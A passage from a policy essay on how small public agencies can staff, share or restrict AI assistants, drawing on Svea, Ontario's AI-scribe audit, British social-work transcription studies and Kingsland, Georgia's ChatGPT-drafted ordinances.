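A government can therefore lose a technical team for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its work. 18F was closed even though its clients were satisfied and its losses were much smaller than in its early years. GDS may have outlasted its sponsors partly because it runs GOV.UK, which the government cannot do without. 18F worked mostly on other agencies' systems, so its closure caused less visible damage at first. A small agency's technician usually looks after something essential, such as email or the network, and is unlikely to attract a national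 politician's attention. A town is more likely to lose its technician through an ordinary budget cut or resignation.

Vendors can also go bankrupt, drop a product or raise their prices, but a contract can require them to give notice and help with the handover. 18F's clients had no such protection when it closed.

A lack of money for upkeep causes problems more slowly. Chu and Rouault (2026), a former chief of staff to Boston's mayor and a former chief technology officer of the US health department, write in *Between Hype and Reality* that governments have treated service improvements as one-time capital projects, when the systems need continuous work. DSIT found a similar bias in Britain, where budgets favour new programmes over running existing ones. An agency that pays for a technologist from a two-year AI grant may lose that person just as the first model retirements and website redesigns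 occur.

### When the team is one person

The national teams had between 90 and 800 people. DSIT found that digital and data roles make up only 2% of staff in British local government, and at that rate an agency needs 50 employees to have one person in such a role. Many small agencies would therefore hire only one technologist, if they could match the pay at all.

Losing an employee hurts a small agency much more than a large team. USDS limited its recruits to four years. 18F once did the same, but it started to offer longer terms because constantly replacing people took up so many resources. A team of 120 with a four-year limit would lose at least 30 people in an average year, but the rest would still know how everything worked. An agency with one technologist loses all of that knowledge when that person leaves. If each employee stays for four years and a replacement takes six months to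 find, the post is empty about 11% of the time.

An agency also needs cover for ordinary absences. Someone who works 40 hours a week is on duty for 24% of the week, before holidays, training and sick leave, while a public chatbot answers questions all night. If it starts giving residents someone else's personal data on a Friday evening, another employee has to know how to switch it off.

Undocumented work can cause failures long after the employee who did it has left. Suppose a town's technologist writes a small program that copies the latest web pages into the AI assistant's index every night, and runs it from a personal staff account. The technologist resigns in March. The town closes the account, as good security requires, and the copying stops, but no one sees an error message. The assistant keeps using its old copy, so nothing seems wrong until the fence fee rises in July and the assistant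 tells residents the old amount.

Vendors can also depend on one person. In the advertising case, the name of a year-long campaign did not match how the contractor had bid for advertisements. Only one person at the contractor knew this, and nobody had written it down. The researchers learned of it after months of analysis, because they kept asking. A large vendor can spread knowledge among several engineers, but the customer cannot assume that it does.

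An agency can reduce its dependence on one technical employee without hiring a second. It can run every program from an agency-owned account, keep written instructions for routine tasks, and train a clerk to rerun the test set and switch off the assistant. The employee's next holiday is an easy chance to test these arrangements. If the clerk cannot run the system for a week using the instructions, the agency will not be able to cope with a six-month absence.

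These measures work best when the employee operates or supervises a system the agency bought. A standard product has a manual, a support line and other users, whereas there may be no other expert on a system that one person built.

### AI coding tools as a substitute for a team

More recently, advocates of small technical teams have answered these objections by pointing to AI coding tools. These tools can write, test and explain whole programs from plain-English instructions, so one employee can do work that used to need several specialists. A town technologist could use such a tool to build a simple assistant in days, generate hundreds of test questions and write a program that reruns them every night.

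The tools also help with some of the weaknesses of a one-person team. A new employee can ask one to explain a predecessor's code, which used to take weeks of reading to understand. In the nightly copying example, a tool with access to the server could probably find the stopped program quickly, once someone asked why the index was out of date. It could also write the missing documentation. But a coding tool can only use information it can access, so it could not have discovered how the advertising contractor bid, which only one person knew.

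Building software was never the largest part of the burden for a small agency, and upkeep is a reason for caution even when building is cheap. In 2026 the British government closed several of its internal AI pilots, even though it said they had improved workplace efficiency. Several had been "superseded by more modern, widely available platforms", according to a government letter quoted in Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*. The government kept working on more specialised tools, such as one that digitises old planning documents. If a national government's general-purpose assistants can go out of date this quickly, a town that builds one is likely to be left maintaining an inferior product.

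Coding tools make it cheaper to rebuild a system, as GDS has had to do with GOV.UK Chat, and they can often fix a program within minutes when a new model version rejects an old setting. But the agency still has to notice the change, decide what a correct answer looks like and check that the repair has not broken something else. The tools can also add to this work by making programs easier to create. An employee who used to maintain two programs may now create twenty, each with its own passwords, suppliers and ways to fail, and the next employee will inherit them all.

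Coding tools help agencies more with operating AI systems and buying them competently than with building them. The state employees who suspected a Medicaid error had a specific complaint but could not analyse the data to prove it. With a coding tool and lawful access to the records, a careful employee with modest technical skills could now do that analysis. A town employee could similarly group a month of chatbot conversations by topic, find every answer that mentioned a permit fee, and compare each one with the fee schedule. They would need enough skill to notice if the tool had dropped records or counted some conversations twice, as the advertising agency's staff failed to do. The vendor would also have to provide the conversations in a usable form, so even an agency with its own technologist depends on its contract.

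## The case for services shared between agencies

Supporters of shared services argue that agencies should share the cost of work that takes about the same effort whether one agency depends on it or fifty do. This includes testing a new model version, examining a vendor's security and covering emergencies at night. For example, a technologist who has written a program to retest one town's assistant every night could run it for forty towns with little extra effort.

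### Fixed and local costs

Suppose a shared service has a fixed cost of F a year, however many agencies join, and each of its n members also spends c a year on work it has to do itself. If the members split the fixed cost equally, each pays F/n + c a year. Suppose F is $300,000, which might cover two engineers and a security test, and c is $6,000 of a clerk's time.

| Members (n) | Share of fixed cost (F/n) | Total per agency (F/n + c) |
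|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 | $306,000 |
| 10 | $30,000 | $36,000 |
| 50 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| 200 | $1,500 | $7,500 |

Agencies get most of the savings from sharing a service while the group is still small. With ten members, the cost to each falls by 88%. Growing from 50 members to 200 saves each one only another $4,500 and makes the group much harder to govern.

The benefit of sharing is clearest for night cover. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 employees on 40-hour weeks, before any leave. No town of 4,000 will hire that many people to monitor a chatbot, but fifty towns might hire them jointly.

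A vendor with many customers also spreads its costs across them, but it decides what to test and who sees the results. It has little reason to publicise a test that its own product failed, whereas a team that works for the agencies can test several products and tell every member how each one did. Agencies can also buy the software from a vendor and share the cost of checking it.

Sharing a service never eliminates local work. A central team can write the question "What does a fence permit cost?" once for all members, but each clerk still has to supply the answer, keep the town's documents current, deal with residents who were charged too much, and answer the phone when the assistant is off.

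The formula also treats F as fixed, but F will rise if every member wants its own version. If each member's special requests add k to the central team's yearly costs, each member pays F/n + k + c. With 50 members and $5,000 of special requests from each, each member's yearly bill rises from $12,000 to $17,000, and adding members does not reduce the extra $5,000. Sharing therefore saves the most when members accept a common product.

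### Four ways to share

Agencies that use common templates, such as the GovAI Coalition's contract clauses, share only the drafting. Joining costs almost nothing, but each agency still has to negotiate, test and monitor on its own.

In joint purchasing, one body runs a competition, checks the vendors and negotiates terms, and each agency then buys from the resulting list. A small town can get contract terms it could not have won alone. The central buyer usually checks products before listing them, but unless it keeps testing them, the town is still responsible for the work after launch.

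The members of a jointly governed platform share the cost of software and staff and decide together what to build. Svea, a Swedish assistant for public employees, and Eneo, an open-source platform that Swedish municipalities share, have both worked this way so far. This arrangement covers much more of the fixed cost, but the members have to agree.

A centrally run service requires the least from member agencies but also gives them the least say, because one government team builds and operates the system for everyone. In Britain, a central government AI team developed Minute, which records meetings and drafts the minutes, and the government said in 2025 that 25 councils were trying it. Estonia's Information System Authority developed Bürokratt, an open-source network of chatbots intended to let people ask a question on one agency's website and reach whichever agency could answer it.

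A central team can take over much more of the upkeep of a note-taker such as Minute than of a public chatbot. Council meetings are much alike, and Minute needs no local documents to summarise one, so the main local task is for an employee to check the draft. A chatbot in the Estonian network, however, can answer only if the responsible agency has supplied correct information and keeps it up to date.

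### Svea, an assistant shared by Swedish public bodies

AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, began the Svea project in late 2023 with three municipalities and three regions. Employees use Svea to summarise and rewrite texts and ask questions about their organisation's documents. It runs on computers in Sweden and uses open language models, which anyone can download and host. More than 50 public bodies took part in 2025, according to AI Sweden's *A shared digital assistant for the public sector*. They ranged from Stockholm to Storfors, a municipality of about 4,000 people.

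The project manager, Jonatan Permert, makes the fixed-cost argument in AI Sweden's *Lessons learned from Svea* (2025). He says that many public bodies have the same needs, and he considers it unsustainable for 600 of them to build their own AI tools.

Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, gave each phase of the project SEK 3 million, roughly $300,000. Members also paid fees. Intel contributed the computing hardware in the first phase, and Airon did in the second. Because the hardware was contributed, a permanent service would cost more than the grants and fees suggest.

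AI Sweden's *En gemensam digital assistent för offentlig sektor*, the prospectus for the second phase of a shared digital assistant project, based fees on each organisation's ability to contribute. A municipality with fewer than 20,000 residents might pay SEK 300,000 and one with about 50,000 residents SEK 500,000, while the largest bodies could pay up to SEK 1 million. Small members would pay less in total but more per resident. At those rates, a municipality of 15,000 would pay SEK 20 per resident, twice as much as one of 50,000.

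Region Skåne, the regional government in southern Sweden, let its small municipalities join the third phase of Svea much more cheaply by applying in groups of at least four. Each municipality in a group paid SEK 0.91 per resident, and the region matched that amount, according to *Ansökan om deltagande i Skånekluster Svea etapp 3* (2025). A small municipality that joined alone owed SEK 300,000, of which the region would pay half, according to the application form, *Ansökan enskild kommun om deltagande i Svea etapp 3 för skånska kommuner* (2025).

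A municipality of 15,000 people would pay SEK 13,650 as part of a group and SEK 150,000 alone. So a small agency's bill can depend more on how the organisers set the fees than on what the service costs to run.

Members also had to supply employees to rate answers so that developers could train the models. The prospectus asked even small members for the equivalent of one full-time employee. But in the second phase, all the members together recorded about 2,000 hours of this work, little more than one full-time employee's year, according to Vinnova's *A common digital assistant for the Swedish public sector*. The terms may have eased before members signed, and in the third phase a small municipality in Skåne owed 100 hours, or 30 if it joined in a group. A consortium that budgets for its members' labour should probably expect much less than the amount first discussed.

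Some upkeep stayed local by design. Each organisation has its own document collection in Svea, and under the prospectus a local data coordinator would maintain it after one or two hours of training. People in such roles were expected to spend at most 10–20% of their working time on the project. Even 10% is about four hours a week, which a town clerk may not have.

AI Sweden's *Strong interest in collaboration on a shared digital assistant* (2025) reports that about 80% of the people using the prototype said it saved them time. The project also trained more than 500 people in its second phase. These results are encouraging, but they are the project's own figures and do not show how often Svea's answers were wrong or whether its accuracy held up over time.

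Secrecy rules make that harder to find out, because Svea's developers cannot view users' chats. They can test the system with prepared questions, but they cannot sample the answers that employees actually receive. As a partial remedy, the team was developing a way for specially trained users to donate harmless conversations. A central team elsewhere could face the same limit. Each member agency would then have to check real conversations itself, so part of what looked like a single fixed cost would recur at every agency.

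AI Sweden never planned to run Svea permanently. Under the prospectus, another organisation should take over, and the third phase, which began in 2026, was supposed to settle how. More than 70 bodies signed up for that phase, according to AI Sweden's *Svea's third phase almost fully subscribed* (2025). Its grant was to help develop a model for long-term funding and operation by October 2026, according to Vinnova's *Phase 3* (2025). Vinnova's record dates from December 2025 and gives no outcome, so it is unclear who will run Svea from 2027.

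### AI-verkstaden and the question of fees

Sweden has started a larger shared programme, AI-verkstaden ("the AI workshop"), under its tax and social insurance agencies. Parliament gave each agency SEK 100 million for 2026, so the programme's first-year budget was more than 60 times that of a Svea grant. In its announcement *Målet för AI-verkstaden*, the tax agency, Skatteverket, promises legal guidance, a secure place to test AI services, and a first set of quality-checked services. Public bodies of any size should be able to use them. The two agencies proposed building up the programme over five years.

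Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försäkringskassan och Skatteverket att etablera en AI-verkstad* requires the agencies to open a limited version by 1 July 2026 and to report by 13 January 2027. It is therefore too early to judge whether the quality checks work or whether small municipalities use the services.

In its budget request for 2027–2029, Skatteverket already expects difficulty funding the programme in the long term. If the service is free, a budget cut could end it. Charging users would make it less dependent on the yearly budget, but municipalities and regions must as a rule put paid services out to tender, according to *Svar på regeringsuppdraget att utreda förutsättningarna för en AI-verkstad* (2026), a study for the government by Försäkringskassan and Skatteverket. The programme might then have to compete for each municipality's business.

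Shared programmes can also duplicate one another. In May 2026 a third body, Sweden's digital government agency Digg, published its own proposal for national cooperation, *Förslag på samverkansstruktur och tjänster för data och AI*. If several national teams each test models and write legal guidance, the country pays the fixed cost of that work several times.

### How Ontario approved its AI note-takers

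Some of the best evidence on checking AI products centrally comes from an audit in Canada. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, set up a list of approved AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and draft the notes. Doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists can buy from the list, and many of them work in practices with no technical staff. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the 20 vendors on the list won approval.

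Vendors first declared that they met a set of requirements, such as having security controls. Supply Ontario then scored them out of 530 points.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average score of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| System security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
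| Note formats and handling of several speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the medical notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |

A vendor could earn almost eight times as many points for its presence in Ontario as for the accuracy of its notes. It needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any criterion, so it could score zero for accuracy, system security and bias controls and still reach 407.

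The accuracy test used two recordings of simulated appointments. Every vendor received both, produced its notes offline and signed a statement that nobody had edited the notes. Medical professionals then compared the notes with the conversations. The auditor pointed out that a vendor could have run the recordings several times or altered the results.

The systems from all 20 approved vendors made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six missed them in both.

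Two recordings are too few to rank vendors reliably, and the products have probably changed since. Even so, the test found serious errors, and the scoring system gave them almost no effect on the outcome. Security checks were also weak. Eleven of the 20 vendors had supplied no independent security audit or certificate, although all had declared that they kept the necessary documents.

The auditor recommended giving accuracy, security and bias more weight and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario refused to change the weights, arguing that the mandatory and scored requirements together gave them enough emphasis. But vendors themselves declared that they met the mandatory requirements, so nobody independently tested accuracy at that stage.

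Supply Ontario did agree to set minimum scores, which is probably the more important change. The pass mark was 70% of the points, so a vendor could score zero on any criterion worth less than 30% and still win approval. Raising the weight of accuracy from 4% to 20% would not have prevented this. Supply Ontario's reply mentions minimum scores for security and privacy but does not clearly commit to one for accuracy. It also agreed to require evidence of bias testing and to consider live demonstrations.

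Doctors are supposed to review the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. The audit does not report any harm to patients from an approved product.

### How one weak check reaches every buyer

A shared check changes how failures are distributed as well as how often they happen. Suppose 50 agencies are considering a product with a serious flaw. If each tests it separately and has a 30% chance of noticing the flaw, about 35 will miss it. A central team with a 90% chance of noticing would do much better on average, but in the one case in ten where it missed the flaw, all 50 agencies would buy the product.

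If the central check is no better than the local ones, there is a 70% chance that all 50 agencies get the flaw. The agencies are also less likely to notice it later, because a clerk who buys from an official list has less reason to test the product again. Problems in a central system can also spread widely, as when Canada's Phoenix pay system paid many federal employees incorrectly.

Local tests are still useful after central approval, especially if agencies share what they find. If each of 50 agencies had an independent 30% chance of noticing a flaw, at least one would almost certainly notice it. Real tests are less independent, because clerks tend to ask similar questions. But a central team could ask each agency to run ten questions of its own every month and report the failures. When one agency found a flaw, the team could fix it for all of them.

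Without a central list, tools often come into use without careful local testing. In September 2024, before Ontario's list existed, an unapproved transcription tool recorded a discussion of patients at a hospital meeting and sent the notes to current and former staff. Buying from the list is optional, so the list cannot prevent every such case, but it gives a small practice a better starting point.

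### Earlier shared services in British government

Governments have tried to save money by sharing services before. In 2012 the National Audit Office examined five centres that handled finance, personnel and similar work for British government departments and other public bodies. The centres had cost £1.4 billion, against an expected £0.9 billion. The government had expected savings of £159 million by 2011, but the centres that tracked their results reported a net cost of £255 million.

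The auditors blamed voluntary membership and excessive tailoring to individual departments. Fewer members joined than planned, so each had to cover more of the fixed cost, and their many special requests made extra work for the central team. A second attempt, with two new centres, had saved about £90 million on an investment of £94 million when it was audited in 2016. By then, the planned move to common software was badly behind schedule.

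An assistant that answers questions from published pages may be easier to share than a payroll system. Two towns with different fence fees can use the same software because the fees are listed in each town's documents, whereas a payroll system has to apply each employer's pay rules in its calculations. The advantage shrinks once the assistant starts to book inspections or issue refunds, because the central team then has to connect it to each town's permit and payment systems.

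The British record is also an argument for compulsory membership, which would guarantee many members, but a town that cannot leave has little power to make a poor service improve. A consortium could instead require members to accept the standard product and commit for, say, three years, then let them leave with their documents and test questions.

### When central funding ends

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which a nonprofit runs, warns American state and local governments about cyberattacks and helps them respond. Federal money let it offer many services free until the federal government ended its funding agreement on 30 September 2025. The center then moved to paid membership. The service survived, but the fees gave the poorest agencies the most reason to leave.

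When agencies leave a shared service, the price can rise for those that stay. Suppose 50 towns share a fixed cost of $300,000 and a government grant covers 80% of it, so each town pays $1,200. If the grant ends, each town's share rises to $6,000. If 20 towns then leave, the other 30 owe $10,000 each, and if ten more leave, the last 20 owe $15,000 each. The service may close even though all 50 towns would have stayed at a price somewhat above $1,200.

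The Swedish projects carry a similar risk. A small municipality in Skåne that joined Svea alone would pay twice the fee if the region withdrew its support. The British government closed several of its own AI pilots in 2026, so a council that relies on a tool such as Minute should ask how long the central team has promised to maintain it.

Members can prepare for this while the grant lasts by agreeing how they would divide the full cost without it, requiring at least a year's notice before the service closes, and building up a reserve to pay for the handover. Open-source software makes it easier for another operator to take over, but someone still has to pay for the computers and staff. Each agency should keep its own copy of its documents and test questions so that it can check a replacement before the shared service shuts down.

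## The case for limiting assistants to work that staff can check

If vendors refuse a town's terms, nobody applies for its technical job, and no consortium covers its area, the town can still use AI for work that an employee reads before anyone relies on it. The clerk can use a model to draft a notice or write up a meeting, but a resident who asks about a fence permit gets the answer from the clerk or the published fee schedule.

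The case is strongest where a wrong answer could deprive someone of a legal right, such as a benefit or an appeal. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns that organisations deploying AI often have fewer resources than its developers and are badly placed to identify risks. The committee wants the law to put responsibility on whoever can best prevent the harm. Until the law changes, a small agency is accountable for errors it may be unable to find.

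Some public bodies already draw a line of this kind. Some British councils ban AI transcription in statutory social work, and some police forces ban it in meetings with social workers and children, according to a webinar transcript, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

### The argument in premises

1. Every assistant makes errors, and its error rate can change after launch.
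2. An agency that cannot monitor a public assistant will not find those errors before serious harm builds up.
3. An employee who reviews AI output before anyone relies on it will catch the errors that matter.
4. The agency has competent employees to do this, and reviewing takes less time than the AI saves.
5. The agency should therefore use AI only where an employee reviews the output.

The first two premises are fairly well supported. Even GOV.UK Chat's large team reached only 90% accuracy, and a town that never retests its assistant cannot notice a new fault. The policy also depends on the third premise, which is much less certain. If reviewers miss most errors, restricting AI to drafts and notes moves the errors from a chat window into letters and official records, where they may last for years.

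### False statements in social work records

British social work offers some of the fullest evidence on how public employees check AI text. Social workers use tools that record a conversation and draft the official document from it. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use them for social care. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, studied these tools in *Scribe and prejudice?* (February 2026). The study drew on 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*.

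Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, described the findings in the CELCIS webinar. Most interviewees said the tools saved time, but the savings ranged from two or three minutes here and there to half the time they spent on documents. Some social workers could finish work at five o'clock for the first time in years. Many said they paid more attention to families because they no longer had to take notes.

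Even the most enthusiastic users had seen errors. One social worker found that a draft described symptoms of suicidal thoughts nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and removed the passage before it entered the council's system. Other drafts gave wrong names. Some included remarks about pets or the weather when the important matter was a child's distress at fights between parents.

Checking habits also varied widely. Some social workers compared the draft line by line with their memory of the conversation, and a few of them saved no time. Others read it in about two minutes and pasted it into the record. Nobody admitted to letting errors through, but several said they had seen possible AI errors in colleagues' records. Either the institute happened to interview unusually careful people, or some of them were missing errors in their own records.

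Interviews cannot show which is the case, because people cannot report errors they did not notice. The 39 interviews also cannot show whether false statements appear in one record in ten or one in a thousand. Councils could find out by comparing a sample of finished records with the recordings, but most focused on measuring efficiency. A few carried out detailed evaluations, some of which involved people with experience of care. Councils with less money often wanted to do the same but could not, so the councils most like a small agency know the least about their own error rates.

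Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland shows why the tools are attractive anyway. Its child and family social workers were working nine hours a week beyond their paid time, and the council could not afford more administrators. Its service director told the webinar that staff in a pilot with the adult protection team saved up to nine hours a week on average. The council then trained 1,100 people, and about 300 of them use the tool regularly. Staff must edit every note and take responsibility for it, and managers check that records are personal to the family and do not look machine-written. The managers' check may improve the style, but it would not catch a false statement that reads well.

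Courts rely on these records, so the errors can do harm beyond the council that made them. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that the tools are affecting "the integrity of written documents". The Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for standard guidance, and in November 2026 the British government published a foundational document mainly for local authorities, according to *AI in social care* (TRFT Library and Knowledge Service, 2026).

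### How reviewers miss errors

Experiments can measure how many errors reviewers miss, which interviews cannot, because the researchers plant the errors and know how many there are. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. These physicians had far more subject expertise than most people who check AI drafts. They may have taken less care than they would with real patients, and planted errors may be harder or easier to spot than natural ones. But if a clerk caught a third of errors, and ten drafts in every hundred contained one, six or seven letters with errors would still go out.

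Confidence is a poor guide to whether a check has worked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote software. They felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault. A clerk makes the same mistake by rereading a permit letter for tone and spelling without checking the fee against the fee schedule.

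Reviewers also check less when they trust the drafter. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which some reviewers were told that 3% of drafts were defective, when the true figure was 30%. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, while reviewers who were told the true figure looked something up in all 40. The reviewers were probably language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people. The direction is still believable, and it suggests that a vendor's claim of "90% response accuracy" could make an agency's staff less careful.

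Better models partly make up for less careful checking. Suppose the share of faulty drafts falls from 10% to 2%, and a reviewer who used to catch half of them stops checking. The share of drafts that go out with errors still falls, from 5% to 2%. But the remaining errors may be harder to spot, and an employee who has seen fifty good drafts in a row has little reason to expect a bad one.

*Counting the Bandages* offers a rule for deciding when an agency could safely skip review. If the true error rate is q, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent drafts is (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. An agency willing to accept errors in 1% of drafts would need about 300 consecutive error-free drafts, all carefully checked. A clerk who produces ten drafts a week would need 30 weeks, and a new model version in that time would restart the count.

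### Missing information and better ways to check

Omissions are especially common in AI-written notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI scribes in which missing information made up 54% to 86% of all errors. In the paper's own test of three commercial products on the same 142 consultations, 31% of 565 notes had at least one verified failure. The rate falls to about 25% when invented dates and identity details are excluded, since a real patient record would have supplied them. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

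A small agency could have a second AI model check the first at little cost, but this works better for false statements than for missing ones. Fox and colleagues gave AI checkers pairs of notes that differed by a single error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the checkers scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs, depending on the design. When a fact was missing, they did so in only 50–63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found a similar gap. The best tool caught 71, all the tools together caught 93, and the seven that every tool missed were deletions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also take up staff time. People may not have the same trouble spotting omissions. In a 2025 experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians noticed missing information about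 as often as objective errors.

Fox and colleagues improved detection of omissions by having their checker list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version flagged 37% of notes with omissions and 6% of complete ones. This is still a weak check, but a clerk can use the same method by hand, writing down each motion, vote and promise during a council meeting and then ticking them off against the AI's draft. The experiment tested software, so nobody knows how much the list would help a person, but the list does give the clerk something definite to look for.

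An agency can also make a check harder to skip. For example, a clerk might have to enter the permit fee from the official schedule before seeing the draft letter. Earlier research cited in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) found that steps that force people to think reduce over-reliance on AI, but that people like them less than easier tools. Managers who judge an assistant by staff satisfaction may therefore remove the steps that make it safe.

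All of this takes time, which puts the fourth premise in doubt. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing. Measured time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt less burdened. The social workers' estimates of time saved could be too generous if they also reflect feeling less burdened.

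An agency cannot tell from accuracy figures alone how much checking to plan for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's to reach the same overall reliability.

The third premise is false as a general claim, because competent people miss many errors in AI text. It is more plausible for short documents when the reviewer knows the subject, has the source open and checks specific facts. A restricted-use policy has to require those conditions, because staff could satisfy an instruction to "review all output" with a two-minute read.

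### Kingsland's AI-written ordinances

In Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, a busy official used AI for drafting without such rules. Reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions used to write laws. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, gave him the full history of his free ChatGPT account, covering 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026, according to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026).

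In December 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT data center rules proposed in another Georgia county and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute and wrote most of the final ordinance. Before the council voted, one member praised the work and said they did not know who had done it. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 on 9 March 2026.

The ordinance allowed large data centers only in light and heavy industrial zones, but Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). The city also had not held the public hearing that Georgia law requires before zoning decisions. Spell maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary. After learning of the problem at an April meeting, he worked on a follow-up email with ChatGPT and asked it to "reword this without sound[ing] like we broke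 the law".

In a public notice that spring, Spell apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight", and the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days to consult residents, according to News4Jax's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). The council later rescinded the ordinance, according to Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026).

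The city passed a second ordinance, on preventing backflow in water pipes, in much the same way. Spell answered "yes" to each of ChatGPT's offers, and ChatGPT expanded a draft into a complete ordinance with a resolution setting fees and a guide for employees. The city adopted the package two weeks later with hardly any changes, Raw Story reports. Kingsland's water superintendent told Hsieh that the package's $25 annual registration fee should have been a one-time charge.

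Spell says Kingsland has few staff and that he often does work that would otherwise go to a lawyer, grant writer or communications officer. He told Transformer that ChatGPT let him hand off routine work and spend more time on construction projects. According to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), he said that a person reviews every ordinance and that the city uses a draft as written if it needs no editing.

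The institute doubts that this review was substantial, because some sessions lasted only three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda. The errors in the adopted ordinances are stronger evidence than the short sessions, since Spell or others could have reviewed the text elsewhere. Mila Gascó-Hernández of the University at Albany, who studies how local governments use AI, told Transformer that she sees public employees using AI output without reading it, reviewing it or adapting it to local conditions.

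The city had time to check the data center ordinance, since nearly 11 weeks passed between the first draft and the vote, and it employed someone who could recognise the wrong water fee. But it seems to have lacked a rule requiring the department responsible for a subject to approve the text before the council saw it. The missing hearing was a failure of the city's own procedure, and a human drafter could have overlooked it too. However, a polished draft can make an ordinance look closer to finished than it is, and the council did not know that a chatbot had written most of this one.

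Kingsland had no AI policy, and Spell needed no purchase, contract or launch to start using ChatGPT. Staff may therefore use an assistant even if their agency declines to deploy one. More than 40% of American public employees used AI tools for work in 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024, according to Transformer. In the Pennsylvania survey of townships and boroughs, more than a quarter of respondents used free personal accounts.

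### What restraint costs

A ban on all AI would probably lead some employees to use it secretly. Those who already save hours with a chatbot have a strong reason to continue, and if they use a personal account, the agency cannot see the conversations or control what happens to residents' data. Kingsland's records came to light only because Spell exported them. An agency will usually do better to approve one tool, provide work accounts and set a few rules. The *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* tell city staff not to enter anything the public should not see, to check output against several sources, and to record their use of AI.

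Residents pay for restraint as well. A town office that opens 40 hours a week is closed for the other 128, and some calls go unanswered even when it is open. Suppose a correct answer from a chatbot is worth b to a resident who would otherwise get none, and a wrong answer does harm h. If the chatbot is right with probability p, it does more good than harm when

p × b > (1 − p) × h, or h/b < p/(1 − p).

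At 90% accuracy the right-hand side is 9, so the chatbot is worth having only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than nine times the benefit of a correct one. It could easily pass this test for questions about library opening hours. It would probably fail for questions about an appeal deadline, where a wrong answer could lead to someone losing their home and a correct one may only save a phone call the next morning.

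The calculation favours the chatbot because it leaves out the cost of monitoring and assumes that p is known and stable. An agency that cannot monitor its assistant does not know p. Even New York City, which has a large technology staff, closed its chatbot for businesses.

The benefit b is also smaller where residents have another way to get the answer. A clear fee page is available at any hour and needs no model. Many people prefer to ask an employee, as most of Riverside's callers seem to. But a resident who reads little English or cannot find the right page may gain a great deal from a chatbot, and that person loses the most from restraint.

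### Uses that would remain

Public opinion gives an agency another reason to take the check seriously. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) studied attitudes to AI notes in social care in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*. Meers told the CELCIS webinar that the team had randomly assigned carers in England to read about an assessment with handwritten notes, AI notes that a social worker checked, or AI notes with no mention of a check. Ratings fell sharply on almost every measure when the scenario mentioned no check. Checked AI notes did better than handwritten ones on transparency and on providing enough information for a fair decision, but worse on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case. The carers who rated checked notes had been told that a social worker reviewed them, so an agency whose staff only skim the notes would not deserve the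 trust those ratings show.

Under a workable version of the policy, a small agency could still use AI for a good deal of its office work:

| Use | Who checks it, and how |
|---|---|
| Letters, notices and web text | The employee responsible compares every fee, date and legal reference with the source |
| Meeting notes | Someone who attended compares the draft with their own list of decisions, within a day or two |
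| Summaries of long documents | The reader opens the original before relying on any point |
| Answers for staff at the counter or on the phone | The employee opens the source passage before repeating the answer |
| Ordinances, fees and policies | The responsible department and a lawyer approve the text, and the council knows that AI helped write it |
| Flagging possible mistakes in staff work | An employee investigates each flag and continues the ordinary checks |

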